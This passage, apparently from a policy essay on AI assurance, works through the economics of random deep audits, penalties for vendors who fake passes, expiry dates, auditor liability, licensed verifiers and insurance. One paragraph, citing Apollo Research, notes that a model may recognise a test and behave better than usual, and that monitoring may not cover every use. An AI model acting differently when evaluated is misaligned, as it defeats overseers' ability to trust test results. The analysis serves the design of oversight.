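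| Detection costs the vendor only $300,000 | 13.3% | $6,700 |
| Both of these | 26.7% | $13,300 |
| Faking also wins $300,000 of profit that the vendor couldn't earn honestly | 34% | $17,000 |

Running a check more often doesn't help if it can't find the fault. Apollo Research gives several reasons why testing a finished AI model might miss a danger. The danger may arise while the company is using the model internally, months before release. It may lie in the company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every use of the model. Or the model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. A deep check would have to examine what the original test could miss, and vendors would have little to fear from one that only repeated that test at greater expense.

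The last row of the table matters because the vendor in the original example could pass honestly but wants to save the $40,000, while a vendor with a bad product has much more to gain from cheating. If the only penalty is losing the contracts it won by cheating, the vendor with the bad product will profit on average at any rate of checking below 100%, ignoring the cost of the fake. Deterring it takes an additional penalty, such as a fine or the loss of customers for its other products.

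Vendors must also believe that checks will happen and be unable to predict who will be checked next. An organiser could publish the number of checks and their results each year, without announcing in advance which vendors it will check. Customers have to hear about a failure and act on it, or *D* will be much lower than expected.

Mistaken accusations also cost money. If deep checks wrongly condemned 2% of the honest vendors they examined, then at *q* = 5% an honest vendor would lose $1,000 on average (0.05 × 0.02 × $1 million). Each wrongly condemned vendor would lose the full $1 million, so the scheme would need to pay for an appeal process.

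### Other ways to keep a pass informative

Random checks mainly discourage faking. Other designs deal with old results or change what assessors gain from being accurate. The table compares them, with rough judgements about who would object.

| Design | Added cost | Likely to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and central payment of auditors | A levy, and staff to assign the auditors | Auditors with a lenient reputation, and their clients |
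| Expiry dates | Twice the renewal work if a pass lasts half as long | Vendors, especially small ones |
| New checks when the model changes | A partial check after each major change | Developers that update often |
| Liability for assessors | Higher audit fees | Audit firms |
| Insurers that set premiums by the result | Low for buyers, but insurers need data on claims | Vendors with weak systems |

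#### Expiry and change

An expiry date is a simple way to handle drift, but it makes every vendor renew, including those whose systems haven't changed. In the earlier example, 9.5% of vendors with a new pass were bad, and 1% of the good ones turned bad each month. If passes last a year and each renewal restores the original 9.5%, an average of 14.8% of vendors with a pass are bad. Cutting the life of a pass to six months lowers this to 12.2%, but if each renewal takes 60 hours, every vendor spends another 60 hours a year.

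Repeating the check when something changes would usually make more sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture at intervals, respond to new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in settings. If only two of a vendor's twelve updates a year replaced the underlying model, checking those two at 20 hours each would take 40 hours, compared with 720 hours for twelve full renewals.

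It is hard to decide which changes should require a new check, and a developer that pays for each one has a reason to call a change minor. A rule tied to public releases would also miss risky models that a company uses only internally, which is one argument for METR's periodic reviews of developers. Requiring checks both at fixed intervals and after a short list of events would take more work than either alone but leave fewer gaps.

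#### Making assessors pay for mistakes

The same arithmetic applies to auditors. If skipping the tests behind a report saves $8,000 and the chance of getting caught is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $160,000 to deter this. If customers could sue for that much, honest auditors would have to buy more insurance and raise their fees. Some small firms might leave the market, and the remaining auditors might refuse to say anything definite. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as someone is still responsible for any harm.

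A verifier could also be penalised by losing its licence, which doesn't require a customer to win a lawsuit. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, propose that governments license private verifiers to test AI systems against public goals. A government could revoke the licence if a verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Under an Ohio bill, courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it submitted to such verification, but an injured person could try to rebut that presumption.

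The presumption gives developers a good reason to take part even if verification saves them no work. But it also makes a favourable result more valuable, and so increases the temptation to seek a lenient verifier. Hadfield and Freedman want several verifiers to compete for licences in each area of risk. That should encourage better methods, but if developers can choose their verifier, verifiers would face much the same temptation to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors did under the usual system. Randomly assigning verifiers to developers would be a sensible addition.

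#### Insurance

Insurers have an unusually direct interest in whether a pass distinguishes good systems from bad ones, because they lose money when they mistake bad systems for good. Suppose a serious failure costs $2 million and happens each year to 1% of good vendors and 5% of bad ones. If 20% of vendors are bad, expected claims average $36,000 per vendor each year. If only 9.5% of the vendors that pass are bad, their expected claims average about $27,600, so an insurer could offer them a discount of $8,400.

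If the artifact deteriorates until 19.3% of vendors that pass are bad, the justified discount falls to about $500. An insurer that kept offering $8,400 off would lose roughly $7,900 a year on each policy, so it would have a strong reason to investigate. Buyers could also learn something from the size of the discount without reading any reports.

This depends on insurers seeing enough claims to notice the decline, which is hard when models change every few months and severe failures are rare. Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers also can't price the risk until the law is clearer about who pays when an AI system causes harm. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle those requests quickly. Partnership on AI doesn't regard insurance as a ready-made way to increase the use of assurance, partly because insurers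 need better assurance first. It also expects insurance to mainly cover legal liability, so premiums would reflect little of the harm that nobody could successfully sue over.
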